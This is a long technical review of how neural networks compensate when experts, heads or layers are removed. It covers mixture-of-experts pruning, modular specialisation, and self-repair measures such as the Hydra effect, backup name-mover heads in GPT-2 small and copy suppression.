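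Engmann and colleagues also tested whether an expert's usual activity predicts how much the model needs it, as engineers who delete experts to save memory often assume. They used four statistics, such as how often the router picks an expert, at five layers in each model. For each statistic, they compared the damage from removing the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked active expert. No statistic reliably predicted which removal would do more harm.

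The router's weight for the token seemed to predict the damage in OLMoE's last layer, but the evidence for this exception is weak. The effect size was 0.231, and Engmann and colleagues dismissed an effect of 0.222 elsewhere because it failed a second statistical test. The OLMoE result also fails that test, with a p-value of 0.019 against their threshold of 0.01 for this comparison.

Removing an expert for all tokens can do far more harm. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) ranked experts by a game-theoretic measure of their contribution. In one layer, removing a single expert cut average accuracy across all the tasks by 16% from 87.8%, while removing all the others made no significant difference. An expert that can do nearly all of its layer's work across different subjects looks more like a general processor than a specialist.

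In the same study, the model answered about 65% of school mathematics problems correctly. Removing its 70 least useful experts, about 27% of the total, lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing one of the most useful experts lowered it by a similar amount, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. So a model can have many dispensable experts and still depend heavily on a few.

### Is the replacement any good?

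*Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) masked some experts, so the router had to choose others. When the model used six experts per token instead of the usual eight, all 100 test answers still counted as good or similar, but only 77 did when 40% of the experts in the late layers were also masked. Re-routing therefore didn't fully make up for the missing experts, at least when the model used six experts per token.

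The router may be the cause. Training scores only the route the model took, so it doesn't directly teach the router which expert would be best if its first choice were missing. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared the router's choices in four models with other selections of the same number of experts. The router chose well for tokens that the model predicted confidently. For the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, better selections consistently existed, but the router's preferences did not help identify them.

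Updating only the last layer's router changed two of the models' results on competition mathematics. This suggests that some failures after an expert is removed may occur because the router doesn't send inputs to a capable replacement that is available.

The replacement might also be a duplicate. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) traces most duplication to experts that see similar tokens during training. Designers usually add a penalty that pushes the router to use all experts about equally, because otherwise a few would get most of the tokens. Early in training, while the router is still unstable, this penalty spreads similar tokens over many experts, which then learn much the same thing.

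*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) gives a constructed example of a layer with both duplicate and specialist experts. In a small version, five equally common inputs each go to a different expert. Experts 1, 2 and 3 are identical and output 1 on any of the first three inputs. Expert 4 outputs 1 only on the fourth input, and expert 5 only on the fifth.

If expert 1 disappears and the router sends its input to expert 2, a duplicate, nothing changes. If expert 4 disappears, no other expert can handle its input. But a score based on the average size of an expert's output ranks the duplicates, which respond to three inputs out of five, above the specialists, which respond to one. Keeping the three highest-scoring experts would therefore keep all three duplicates and lose both specialists. Keeping one duplicate and both specialists would lose nothing, provided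 the router sends the first three inputs to the remaining duplicate.

None of these experiments measured what the replacement expert does on other tasks. That measurement would be the most direct way to tell whether the expert is a general resource, a duplicate or a specialist in something related.

### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether experts specialise in subjects or only in particular words and grammatical patterns. A good explanation, from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, is that much of the specialisation is in neurons and each expert contains a mixture of them.

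One study examined six models as they read chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. It scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the routing weight of its expert, and kept the top 6.25%. Two text samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Randomly chosen sets of neurons would share about 6%.

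These overlaps are higher than those Han and colleagues found in ordinary language models, partly because two samples of similar text are more likely to share neurons than two different tasks. Multiple-choice and free-answer text on the same subject shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. Some of the apparent specialisation in medicine, for example, may therefore be specialisation in quiz questions about medicine.

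The experts are partly specialized. For each domain, 13–23% of experts contained 66–83% of the neurons that were important only for that domain. The router also sent these experts more of the domain's text. But they contain neurons for other domains too, so removing one would probably damage parts of several abilities and leave most of each intact.

This may be why individual neurons are better to remove than whole experts. Zhou and colleagues deleted a quarter of the neurons inside the experts of six models, choosing them from across all the experts, and the models kept 91–98% of their performance. In one model, this scored 2.9 percentage points higher than a method that deletes whole experts, averaged over eleven tasks.

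### When separate wiring produces separate jobs

The wiring of a mixture-of-experts layer doesn't force the experts to divide their work by subject. Béna and Goodman's *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* found that only extreme separation between modules reliably produced specialists. Specialisation also emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and it emerged more readily when the network had few resources. The effect of limited resources makes sense, because a module with plenty of room can learn every job, which leaves little pressure during training to divide the jobs among modules.

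In 2022 Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie asked a similar question in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, using artificial data whose modular structure they knew in advance. Modular designs helped, but systems that had to learn how to divide the work among their modules did not get the full benefit.

One way to encourage division is to make modules compete. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of 512 neurons in an image classifier into four groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest response stays on, and training minimises

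*L* = *L*_task + α[average *H*(*q*) − *H*(average *q*)].

Here *q* is a set of four probabilities based on how strongly the groups respond, and *H* is entropy, which is 0 when one group has all the probability and about 1.39 when all four are equal. The first term in the brackets favours a clear winner for each image. The second favours equal use of the groups over many images. Without the second term, one group could win every time. Neither term uses the images' labels.

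The groups did specialise, for instance in dogs or vehicles. Rossigneux and Haroun measured this by mutual information, which is how much the winning group tells us about the image's class. Out of a possible 1.39, it was 0.65 with competition and 0.04 in an ordinary network, and competition lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Another method, which penalises connections between groups, made the wiring more separate but raised mutual information to just 0.05, so the groups' functions were hardly more separate than in the ordinary network.

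They then removed one group at a time and measured how much accuracy fell on the classes usually sent to that group and on all the other classes. The table gives the average drops, in percentage points, for one trained network of each kind.

| Network | Layer | Drop for the group's own classes | Drop for other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With competition | second | 22.4 | 11.4 |
| With competition | third | 27.3 | 9.2 |
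| Ordinary | second | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary | third | 19.9 | 13.1 |

Failures were only partly local, even with competition. In the second layer, damage to a group's own classes exceeded damage to other classes by 11.0 points with competition and 10.6 without it, so competition made the damage smaller but hardly more selective. Competition helped more in the third layer, where the difference was 18.2 points with it and 6.8 without it. Some damage to other classes is unavoidable, because a class is assigned to the group that wins most of its images, and other groups handle the rest.

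The idle groups weren't useful reserves either. When Rossigneux and Haroun turned all of them on, accuracy fell from 58.1% to 53.5% in a network with competition in the second layer, and from 59.4% to 36.2% in one with competition in both layers. Groups that had never worked alongside the winner apparently interfered with it. Groups that had instead all stayed active during training developed recognisable specialities but worked poorly alone, because they had come to rely on each other.

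### Noise, distance and separate channels

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, got modules to form without dividing the neurons into groups beforehand. They trained a small network to compute four outputs, each depending on only one of four inputs, and added random noise to each neuron during training. The network mixed the inputs together when the noise had a fixed size, but developed four separate channels when the noise grew with the neuron's activity, as it does in many biological neurons.

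Suppose an output should equal *x*₁, where *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 10. A mixed network could compute *x*₁ + *x*₂ in one neuron and *x*₂ in another, then subtract. A modular network would carry *x*₁ in a neuron of its own. If the variance of each neuron's noise equals its activity (Poisson noise), the modular network's output has a variance of 1. The mixed network's output has a variance of 11 + 10 = 21, because the subtraction cancels *x*₂ but not the noise that comes with it. If the noise has a fixed size instead, some ways of mixing the inputs add no extra variance, so separating them brings no advantage.

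Qian and colleagues turned this into a penalty that doesn't require adding noise. For each connection, the penalty multiplies the squared weight by the squared activity of the sending neuron. Networks trained with it coped better with noise than networks trained with a standard weight penalty, but only when they had enough training data to form modules. The amount of data needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

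Dropout also produced separate channels in this network, because switching off a very active neuron causes a larger disturbance. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout gave GPT-2 small its backup heads. Dropout could have both effects, since each channel contains several neurons that may be able to cover for one another.

Withstanding noise is very different from withstanding the loss of a module, though. If a perfectly modular version of this network lost the channel for *x*₁, the other three outputs would be fine, but no other channel could take over because none would have received *x*₁. This tension seems to be general, since the connections that would let a failure spread are often the ones that would let another part compensate.

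Modules can still help with new inputs. Qian and colleagues trained networks on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using only points where both inputs had the same sign, and tested them on points where the signs differed. A network with a separate branch for each input did nearly as well on the new points as on the old ones, while fully connected networks did much worse. Each branch had learned the square of its input, and later layers combined the two.

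This benefit came from building the branches in from the start, and Qian and colleagues didn't show that the penalty would produce it. Building in the branches didn't guarantee the benefit either. In a closely related test, two or three of 20 modular networks found a different function that fitted the training points equally well but was wrong elsewhere.

Penalising long connections has a similar effect. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train agents to move around small grids. They gave every neuron a position, penalised connections by strength and length, and let neurons swap places to shorten important connections. To find modules, they looked for groups of neurons with strong internal connections and merged neighbouring groups whenever this improved a combined score.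 The score was higher when groups had few outside connections and when their neurons tended to be active together.

The modules corresponded to directions of movement. Disabling one module cut one agent's forward and backward moves by 83%, and disabling a module in another agent cut its up and down moves by 95%. When the grid contained moving obstacles, disabling a module made the agent succeed less often, but the share of its moves that ended in failure didn't rise, so its remaining decisions were still sound. The failure was local in the sense that matters for safety, but the agent didn't recover, because an agent that can't move up may never reach a goal above it.

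Reversing the signs of a module's weights did much more harm than disabling the module. In one agent, disabling a module cut the average reward by 36%, while reversing a module's signs cut it by 73%. Han and colleagues similarly found that misleading activity harmed a language model much more than missing activity did. Dividing a network into modules gives little protection against a part that keeps sending wrong signals.

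The separation also lowered the agents' average reward. By the time modules appeared, it had fallen by 11–13% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in a third.

### Identical modules that swap roles

Experts have different weights, so deleting one deletes whatever only it had learned. A network can instead use many copies of one module, all with the same weights. *The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) reviews such networks, including one that Pedersen and Risi built in 2022. In that network, each copy receives one input, such as a reading from a robot's sensor, and the network adds up the copies' outputs before choosing an action.

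Pedersen and Risi shuffled the inputs while the network was running, so that a copy could suddenly receive a different signal. The network kept working, because the copies changed roles to suit their new inputs and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But the copies needed time to adjust, and performance got worse when the shuffles were more frequent.

Copies can only divide the work if something distinguishes them. Two identical modules with the same input and no randomness will always produce the same output, which Kvalsund and Lepperød call the "symmetry dilemma". The usual solution is to give each copy a different part of the input. The shared weights allow every copy to play any of the roles, and the role it plays depends on the input it receives.

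The shuffling experiment is limited evidence of general processing. It mostly shows that the parts are interchangeable, since every copy can do every job, but all the jobs belong to one task. Shuffling also removes no information, because every signal still reaches some copy. If a copy and its sensor were both lost, the remaining copies would still be able to process that sensor's signal but would no longer receive it.

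Other work in the review comes closer to recovery. In 2006, Christensen simulated a swarm of up to about 3,500 robot modules that had learned to assemble into set shapes. When modules were removed, the swarm rearranged itself to restore the shape. In 2020, Huang and colleagues trained one module to control every limb of many robot bodies. It could also control bodies it had never encountered in training, which is better evidence of generality, although the task was still walking.

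## How is recovery measured when a part is removed?

To measure recovery, researchers compare how much a component adds to the answer in the intact network with how much worse the answer gets when the component is removed. If a component adds a lot but removing it makes the answer only slightly worse, changes elsewhere in the network have offset most of the loss. These measurements cover a single forward pass.

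### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

If the final rescaling factor stays fixed, a token's logit is the sum of one term from each component that wrote to the residual stream at that position. Each term is that component's direct effect, and one ordinary run gives all of them.

The total effect takes a second run, in which the researchers ablate one component and let all later components respond. It is the new logit minus the old one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, combine the two quantities:

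self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the total effect of the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's own direct effect.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a head adds 1.5 to the logit of the correct token and an ablation reduces this contribution to zero. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 1.5. If it falls by only 0.5, self-repair is −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1.0, so the network has compensated for two thirds of the removed contribution.

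Since the terms add up, that 1.0 has to come from changes in the direct effects of later components or from the rescaling step. Researchers can find the source by measuring each later component's direct effect before and after the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* did this for whole layers of a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the logit by less than that layer's direct effect, even though the removal could also have disrupted later layers. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

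If removing the head in the example instead lowered the logit by 2.5, self-repair would be −1.0. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, because later components do worse without the head's output. Repair and breakage can happen together, and the formula gives only the net result.

The measure therefore works poorly for early components. *The Hydra Effect* found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they mostly prepare information for later layers. If a network lost an early head and made up for half the damage, its self-repair score would still be negative.

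Positive self-repair doesn't always mean that a spare part took over. *The Hydra Effect* illustrates this with two tiny networks in which one part passes on a value *u* and a second part adjusts it. In the first network, the second part always subtracts whatever the first part sends, so the output is always zero. In the second network, the second part adds nothing while the first part works and supplies *u* when the first part fails, so the output is always *u*. Removing the first part changes neither output, and the formula gives a self-repair of *u* both times, although only the second network has a backup that replaces the missing value.

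*The Hydra Effect* used a narrow set of prompts and removed entire layers. Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its own training data and removed single attention heads. Many heads showed partial self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes removing a head that had supported the correct token even raised that token's logit.

This variation also makes percentages unreliable. If a head adds 0.01 to a logit and removing it happens to raise that logit by 0.2, the head counts as 2,100% repaired. Rushing and Nanda therefore focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. That seems sensible, but their averages describe repair on those tokens rather than on typical ones.

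### Three heads and eight backups

The standard case for studying recovery is still the "Mary and John" problem in GPT-2 small, known as indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues identified three primary name-mover heads and eight backup heads involved in this task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how the direct effects change when the three primary heads are set to zero. The score is how far the right name leads the wrong one. The figures below are rounded, and the row for everything else is the total minus the heads' contributions.

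| Contribution to the lead | Intact | Primary heads removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primary name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Lead of the right name | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The three heads contributed 2.52 to the lead, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28. Self-repair is therefore about 2.24, or 89% of the heads' contribution.

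Only about half of the recovery after the three name movers are removed comes from the eight documented backups. The rest comes from the remaining heads, which as a group counted against the right name before the removal and in its favor afterwards. They include the two heads that Wang and colleagues found working against the right name, so some of the change is probably those heads working against it less. Some may also come from rescaling, because Gong and colleagues used each run's own rescaling factor.

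A drop of 0.28 is 11% of the lead, compared with the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported. The two groups used different sentences, and Gong and colleagues used zero ablation while Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. Either difference could have affected the percentages.

### When two removals do more harm together

Removing only the backups from the intact model understates their importance. Removing all eight lowers the lead by just 0.30, but removing them along with the three primary heads lowers it by 1.30. Gong and colleagues also added up the damage from removing each of the eleven heads alone and got 0.67, so the joint damage was 1.9 times the sum. For random sets of the same size, the joint damage was about equal to the sum.

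The excess is an interaction. For two components A and B,

interaction = *D*(A and B) − *D*(A) − *D*(B),

where *D* is the damage from a removal. If the three primaries count as A and the eight backups as B, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72.

The interaction also measures how much B's importance grows after A is removed, because *D*(A and B) − *D*(A) is the damage from removing B when A is already gone.

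The toy network that computes 86 + 15 shows what this method can and can't distinguish. The table uses the same invented wirings as before, and damage is how far 101's lead over 102 falls.

| Wiring | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Damage from removing B, with A → without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same information carried twice | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 → 2 |
| B is a backup | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 → 3 |
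| B is a counterweight | 3 | −2 | 3 | 2 | −2 → 0 |

Two parts that simply carry the same information don't interact, because neither changes when the other is removed. A backup and a counterweight both give a positive interaction, so telling them apart requires the last column. Removing the backup has a larger effect after A is removed than before, whereas removing the counterweight no longer has any effect.

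### Searching a network that is already damaged

Gong and colleagues turned this comparison into a search method called conditional co-ablation. Someone must first supply the primary set, here the three name movers. The method then works through every other head:

1. Remove the head from the intact model and record how all the logits change.
2. Remove the primary set, and treat the result as a new starting point.
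3. Remove the head from this damaged model and record how the logits change again.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

In symbols, the score of head *u* is

score(*u*) = *E*(change without the primaries) − *E*(change with the primaries),

where *E* is the size of a set of logit changes *v*:

*E*(*v*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)².

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the intact model assigns to token *i*, and *v̄* is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and such a change has size zero. Gong and colleagues average *E* over many prompts.

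With only two possible answers, *E* is a constant times the square of the change in the lead. Without the constant, the backup in the table scores 3² − 0² = 9, the duplicate 2² − 2² = 0 and the counterweight 0² − (−2)² = −4. So the method ranks backups highest and pure counterweights lowest. It is less reliable for a part that opposes the answer in the intact model and supports it after the removal. For example, a part that went from −2 to 3 would score 5.

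#### Why a dormant backup can be invisible

The method needs the damaged model because a perfectly dormant backup can look just like a useless part. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let the push towards the right answer be

*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*,

where *q* is 1 when the primary is present and 0 when it is missing, and *b* is the backup's activity, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. With the primary present, the push is 1 whatever *b* is. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and its gradient is zero too. A third part that is equally active but connected to nothing would give exactly the same measurements. Once the primary is gone, the push equals *b*, so the backup carries the whole answer.

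The proof covers only scores based on a single component's activity, gradient and ablation effect, so the intact model can still contain other clues. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely each head's activity rose and fell with that of the primaries, they did almost as well as with their own method. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name did slightly better still, but this requires knowing what a name mover does.

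With more than one primary, a candidate can interact with each of them and with every combination of them, so three primaries give seven interactions per candidate. The sum of these interactions is the total change in the candidate's effect. The method gets this total from two runs per candidate, without measuring each interaction separately. This total doesn't show which primary a backup covers for.

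#### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on the eight documented backups using ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best standard method they ran on the intact model, a refinement of attribution patching, scored 0.665. Measuring the heads only in the damaged model scored 0.758, so most of the gain comes from comparing the two states. The same comparison using gradients instead of ablations scored 0.938.

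A method can score high on this measure and still produce a fairly rough shortlist of backups. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the method's top eight heads, and about six were in its top 20. Some of the other heads near the top may be real backups that Wang and colleagues left out, since they listed only the eight heads with the strongest direct influence after the removal.

Gong and colleagues tested whether any damage of similar size would make the same backup heads respond. They tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the real primaries in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output and their depth in the network. Using these sets in place of the real primaries gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. This is good evidence that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

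The test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to the right name and could copy it but contribute little. Three of the five heads on this list were already documented as backups. The method scored 0.983 on the list, while ordinary single ablation scored 0.444.

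### Holding the backups still

A head might become more active after a removal without contributing to the recovery. The freezing test checks for this by removing the primaries while holding some other heads at their outputs from the intact model. If the lead falls further than it does without freezing, the response of those heads was helping.

Freezing the eight documented backup heads reduced the lead by 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 by which their direct effect had grown. This is probably because other heads respond when the backups can't, which would mean the test underestimates what the backups normally do.

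| Eight heads held fixed | Further fall in the lead | Documented backups among them (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top heads from conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
| Heads most active alongside the primaries | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top heads from refined attribution patching | 1.36 | 0 |
| Random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation passed this test, but so did a set that contained no documented backups. A large loss therefore shows that a group of heads matters to the recovery, but not that the group contains the backups.

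One reason is that some parts are counterweights, which push against the right answer. In the toy network, the lead is 1 after A is removed because B stops subtracting 2. Holding B at −2 would reduce the lead to −1, so the test would show a repair of 2 by B even though B never supports the answer. Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how much their direct effect rose after the removal, and the top eight repeatedly included one of the two heads that oppose the right name. Freezing those eight heads lowered the lead by 1.62.

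#### Does the method work elsewhere?

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small is the only case with documented backup heads, so Gong and colleagues used freezing to create a reference for testing the conditional co-ablation score in other cases. They froze heads one at a time and compared each head's contribution to recovery with its score. They did this for four kinds of primary head, including name movers and induction heads (which continue repeated sequences), with three forms of prompt for each.

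The two rankings were positively correlated in 11 of the 12 cases, but only weakly. The average rank correlation was 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads and close to zero for duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated words. So growth in importance gives some indication of which heads help with recovery, but outside the documented case it is a poor way to identify individual heads.

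Gong and colleagues also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family. In every model, removing the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by the method did more damage than removing the four with ten random heads. Random heads are an easy comparison, though, and in three of the eight models, removing the next-strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the heads the method chose. The refined form of attribution patching did about as well as the method on average. Total damage also can't distinguish a backup from a head that was important all along.

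### Activity outside its normal range

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but became more cautious after finding that some of the repair came from the rescaling step, which responds to any change in the size of the residual stream. In one case, they zeroed a head so late in the network that only rescaling could cause repair, and the correct token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been increasing it. Models are never trained with a head deleted, so some apparent recovery may be an accidental effect of putting the model in a state that doesn't occur in training.

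Rescaling doesn't explain the IOI backups. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling factors fixed, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance and the method's score rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the rescaling, avoiding zero ablation, or changing a head's output only in the input to particular later components. The last option can hide the recovery being measured. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared fully removing retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, with cutting only their direct input to selected later heads. On average, the backup heads contributed more after the full removal, but about the same or slightly less after the cut. The backups therefore seem to depend on changes that reach them indirectly, which the narrower intervention blocks.

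### The choice of replacement

The method used to remove the primary heads has little effect on which heads look like backups. Gong and colleagues got an ROC-AUC between 0.941 and 0.974 whether they replaced activity with zeros, averages, samples from other prompts or random noise. The amount of repair depends more on the method.

Researchers can mismeasure self-repair if they assume, as they often do, that an ablation brings a head's direct effect to zero. Rushing and Nanda could assume this because their replacement activity came from unrelated text. If the replacement instead comes from a prompt where the other name is correct, a head that added 1.5 to the lead may now subtract 1.5, a change of −3 in its direct effect. If the lead falls by 2, self-repair is −2 − (−3) = 1. Someone who assumed a change of −1.5 would get −0.5 and report breakage instead of repair. A single replacement can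 also be unrepresentative, so *The Hydra Effect* averaged over patches from 15 other prompts.

The direction of patching also matters, because corrupting a component in a clean run often gives a different score from restoring it in a corrupted run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference between the two scores is an interaction between the component and the rest of the network. For the IOI backups this interaction is negative, which lowers their score in the usual test, where the rest of the network is clean.

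Testing heads by restoring them instead doesn't solve the problem. Heads that detect repeated names then score near zero, because restoring one does little unless the heads it works with are also restored. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation between the two tests' rankings of heads was only 0.15. The rankings agreed much better when the clean and corrupted prompts were nearly identical.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) attributes a similar disagreement to redundancy, where patching any one part is enough to change the answer but no single part is necessary. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) tested five circuits in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In each circuit, the effects of patching and ablating the same parts differed by 0.22 to 0.85.

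Removing more of a network can do less harm. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activity of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered it by about 4.7. The other 118 heads must therefore push towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone, so the damage from a large ablation doesn't measure how much the removed parts contributed.

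### Ceilings, and how much of the removal they hide

Accuracy is a bad measure of recovery when the intact model prefers the right answer by a large margin. After Gong and colleagues removed the primary and backup parts together, GPT-2 small lost half of its margin but still preferred the right name in 71% of sentences. A smaller loss might not change any answers.

A ceiling on accuracy can also create the appearance of a backup. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the correct answer's logit lead and everything else subtracts 1, so the lead is 3. Removing either part reduces the lead to 1, and the answer is still right. Removing both reduces it to −1, and the answer is wrong. Accuracy drops only when both parts are removed, as it would if one were a backup for the other. But the logit lead falls by 2 when either part is removed and by 4 when both are, so there is no interaction between them.

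Ahmad and colleagues point out that a single ablation also can't distinguish a part that switches on after a failure from one that responds in proportion to the missing signal. Gong and colleagues turned the three name movers down in steps of a quarter and measured how much damage removing a backup did at each step. The average damage per backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The documented backups were therefore already contributing a little before any failure, and their contribution grew steadily as the name movers weakened.

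### The same answer by a different computation

The lead compares only two logits, so it can recover even if the model is now doing a different computation. Wang and colleagues found that only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble the name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. One mainly copies the wrong name from its first appearance, and another seems to track the subjects of clauses. They described this behavior in the intact model, so the heads may behave differently after the removal, but there is little reason to expect all eight to be exact replacements.

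A stricter test is whether a proposed circuit responds to damage as the full model does. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole of GPT-2 small, then compared the remaining leads. The two leads stayed close when they removed random selections or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the selections that would produce the largest gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. Even with the eight backup heads included, the circuit failed to predict how the full model would respond to some removals.

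A circuit can match the size of the full model's recovery more closely on this test even when its added heads are a worse match for the ones that produce the recovery. Gong and colleagues began with a circuit that lacked the backups and differed from the full model by 0.47 in its response to losing the primaries. Adding their method's top eight heads reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding the heads with the largest effects in the damaged model reduced it to 0.18. But when they removed each set from the model along with the primaries, the change in output resembled the effect of removing the documented backups much less for the second set than for the first.

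The removed component may also have supplied information that later layers use for other purposes. *The Hydra Effect* measured how much of the answer's logit came back, and its experiments couldn't show whether the compensating layer had replaced that other information.

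## What compensates for a removed part?

Much of the compensation comes from parts that had been counteracting the removed one and now do so less. Some comes from heads that support the answer more than before, and some is a side effect of the step that rescales the residual stream. Researchers found these mechanisms between 2022 and 2024, mostly by deleting one part and seeing what else changed. In 2026 Ahmad and colleagues tested whether a single rule could explain most of them.

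### The Hydra effect

In one example from *The Hydra Effect*, removing attention layer 18 from a 32-layer model made attention layer 20 do much more to raise the score of the token that the model rated most likely. The other attention layers hardly changed. The model was trained without dropout, so it had never had to work with layers missing.

The MLP layers after the removed attention layer also changed. In the intact model, many of them lowered the leading token's logit, and they lowered it more when the attention layer raised it more. *The Hydra Effect* calls this erasure. Without the attention layer, they lowered the logit less. The removal therefore led to two kinds of compensation, one from layer 20, which looks like a backup, and one from the MLPs, which seem to counterbalance the attention layer.

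Later attention layers did much more of the compensating when the removed layer was early in the network. By layer 22, the MLPs' response was the better predictor of how much the model would recover, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from them. Compensation in this model was also most predictable at layer 23, where it consisted mainly of the MLPs no longer opposing the removed layer. The removed layer's direct effect there explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

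A model in normal use never loses a layer, so reserving capacity for that event seems wasteful. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that training updates may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can compensate. Released opposition doesn't need this explanation if the opposing parts are useful when nothing is broken, and there is good evidence that at least one of them is.

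### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the two heads in GPT-2 small that push against the right name in the "Mary and John" problem. This is head 10.7, meaning head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. They found that it does much the same thing in all kinds of text:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
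2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

This usually improves the model's predictions, because repeating an earlier word is often a mistake. In the "Mary and John" problem, the right answer repeats an earlier word, so the same behaviour makes the model less likely to give it.

To measure how much of the head's direct effect comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from its output. They kept only the output from words that the model was strongly predicting, and only the part of that output that lowered those words' logits. Using this reduced output changed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head's direct contribution altogether, so copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on ordinary web text.

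Copy suppression leads to self-repair because it depends on an earlier prediction. If the name movers are removed, the model predicts the right name less strongly before layer 10, so head 10.7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component's contribution to the right name rose after the removal. Head 10.7 and the other opposing head, 11.10, together accounted for 39% of the total rise.

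That leaves most of the recovery unexplained. Part of the remainder comes from backup heads, which had no large negative effect in the intact model and began to support the right name after the removal. McDougall and colleagues describe the backup heads' mechanism as qualitatively different from copy suppression. They also found that the stream direction that represents the predicted word has little influence on self-repair, so it was unclear which signal the later heads responded to.

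### Rescaling and opposing neurons

Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number, *S*, that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, because components that favour the same token tend to write in similar directions. The model then divides by a smaller number, *S*′, which enlarges every contribution that remains. For a head with nothing after it except this step, Rushing and Nanda show that

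Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE,

where "logit" is the correct token's original logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect.

For illustration, suppose the logit is 15, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss without any other component changing its output.

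Rushing and Nanda checked this with a head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. Across several models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. The estimate is rough, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100.

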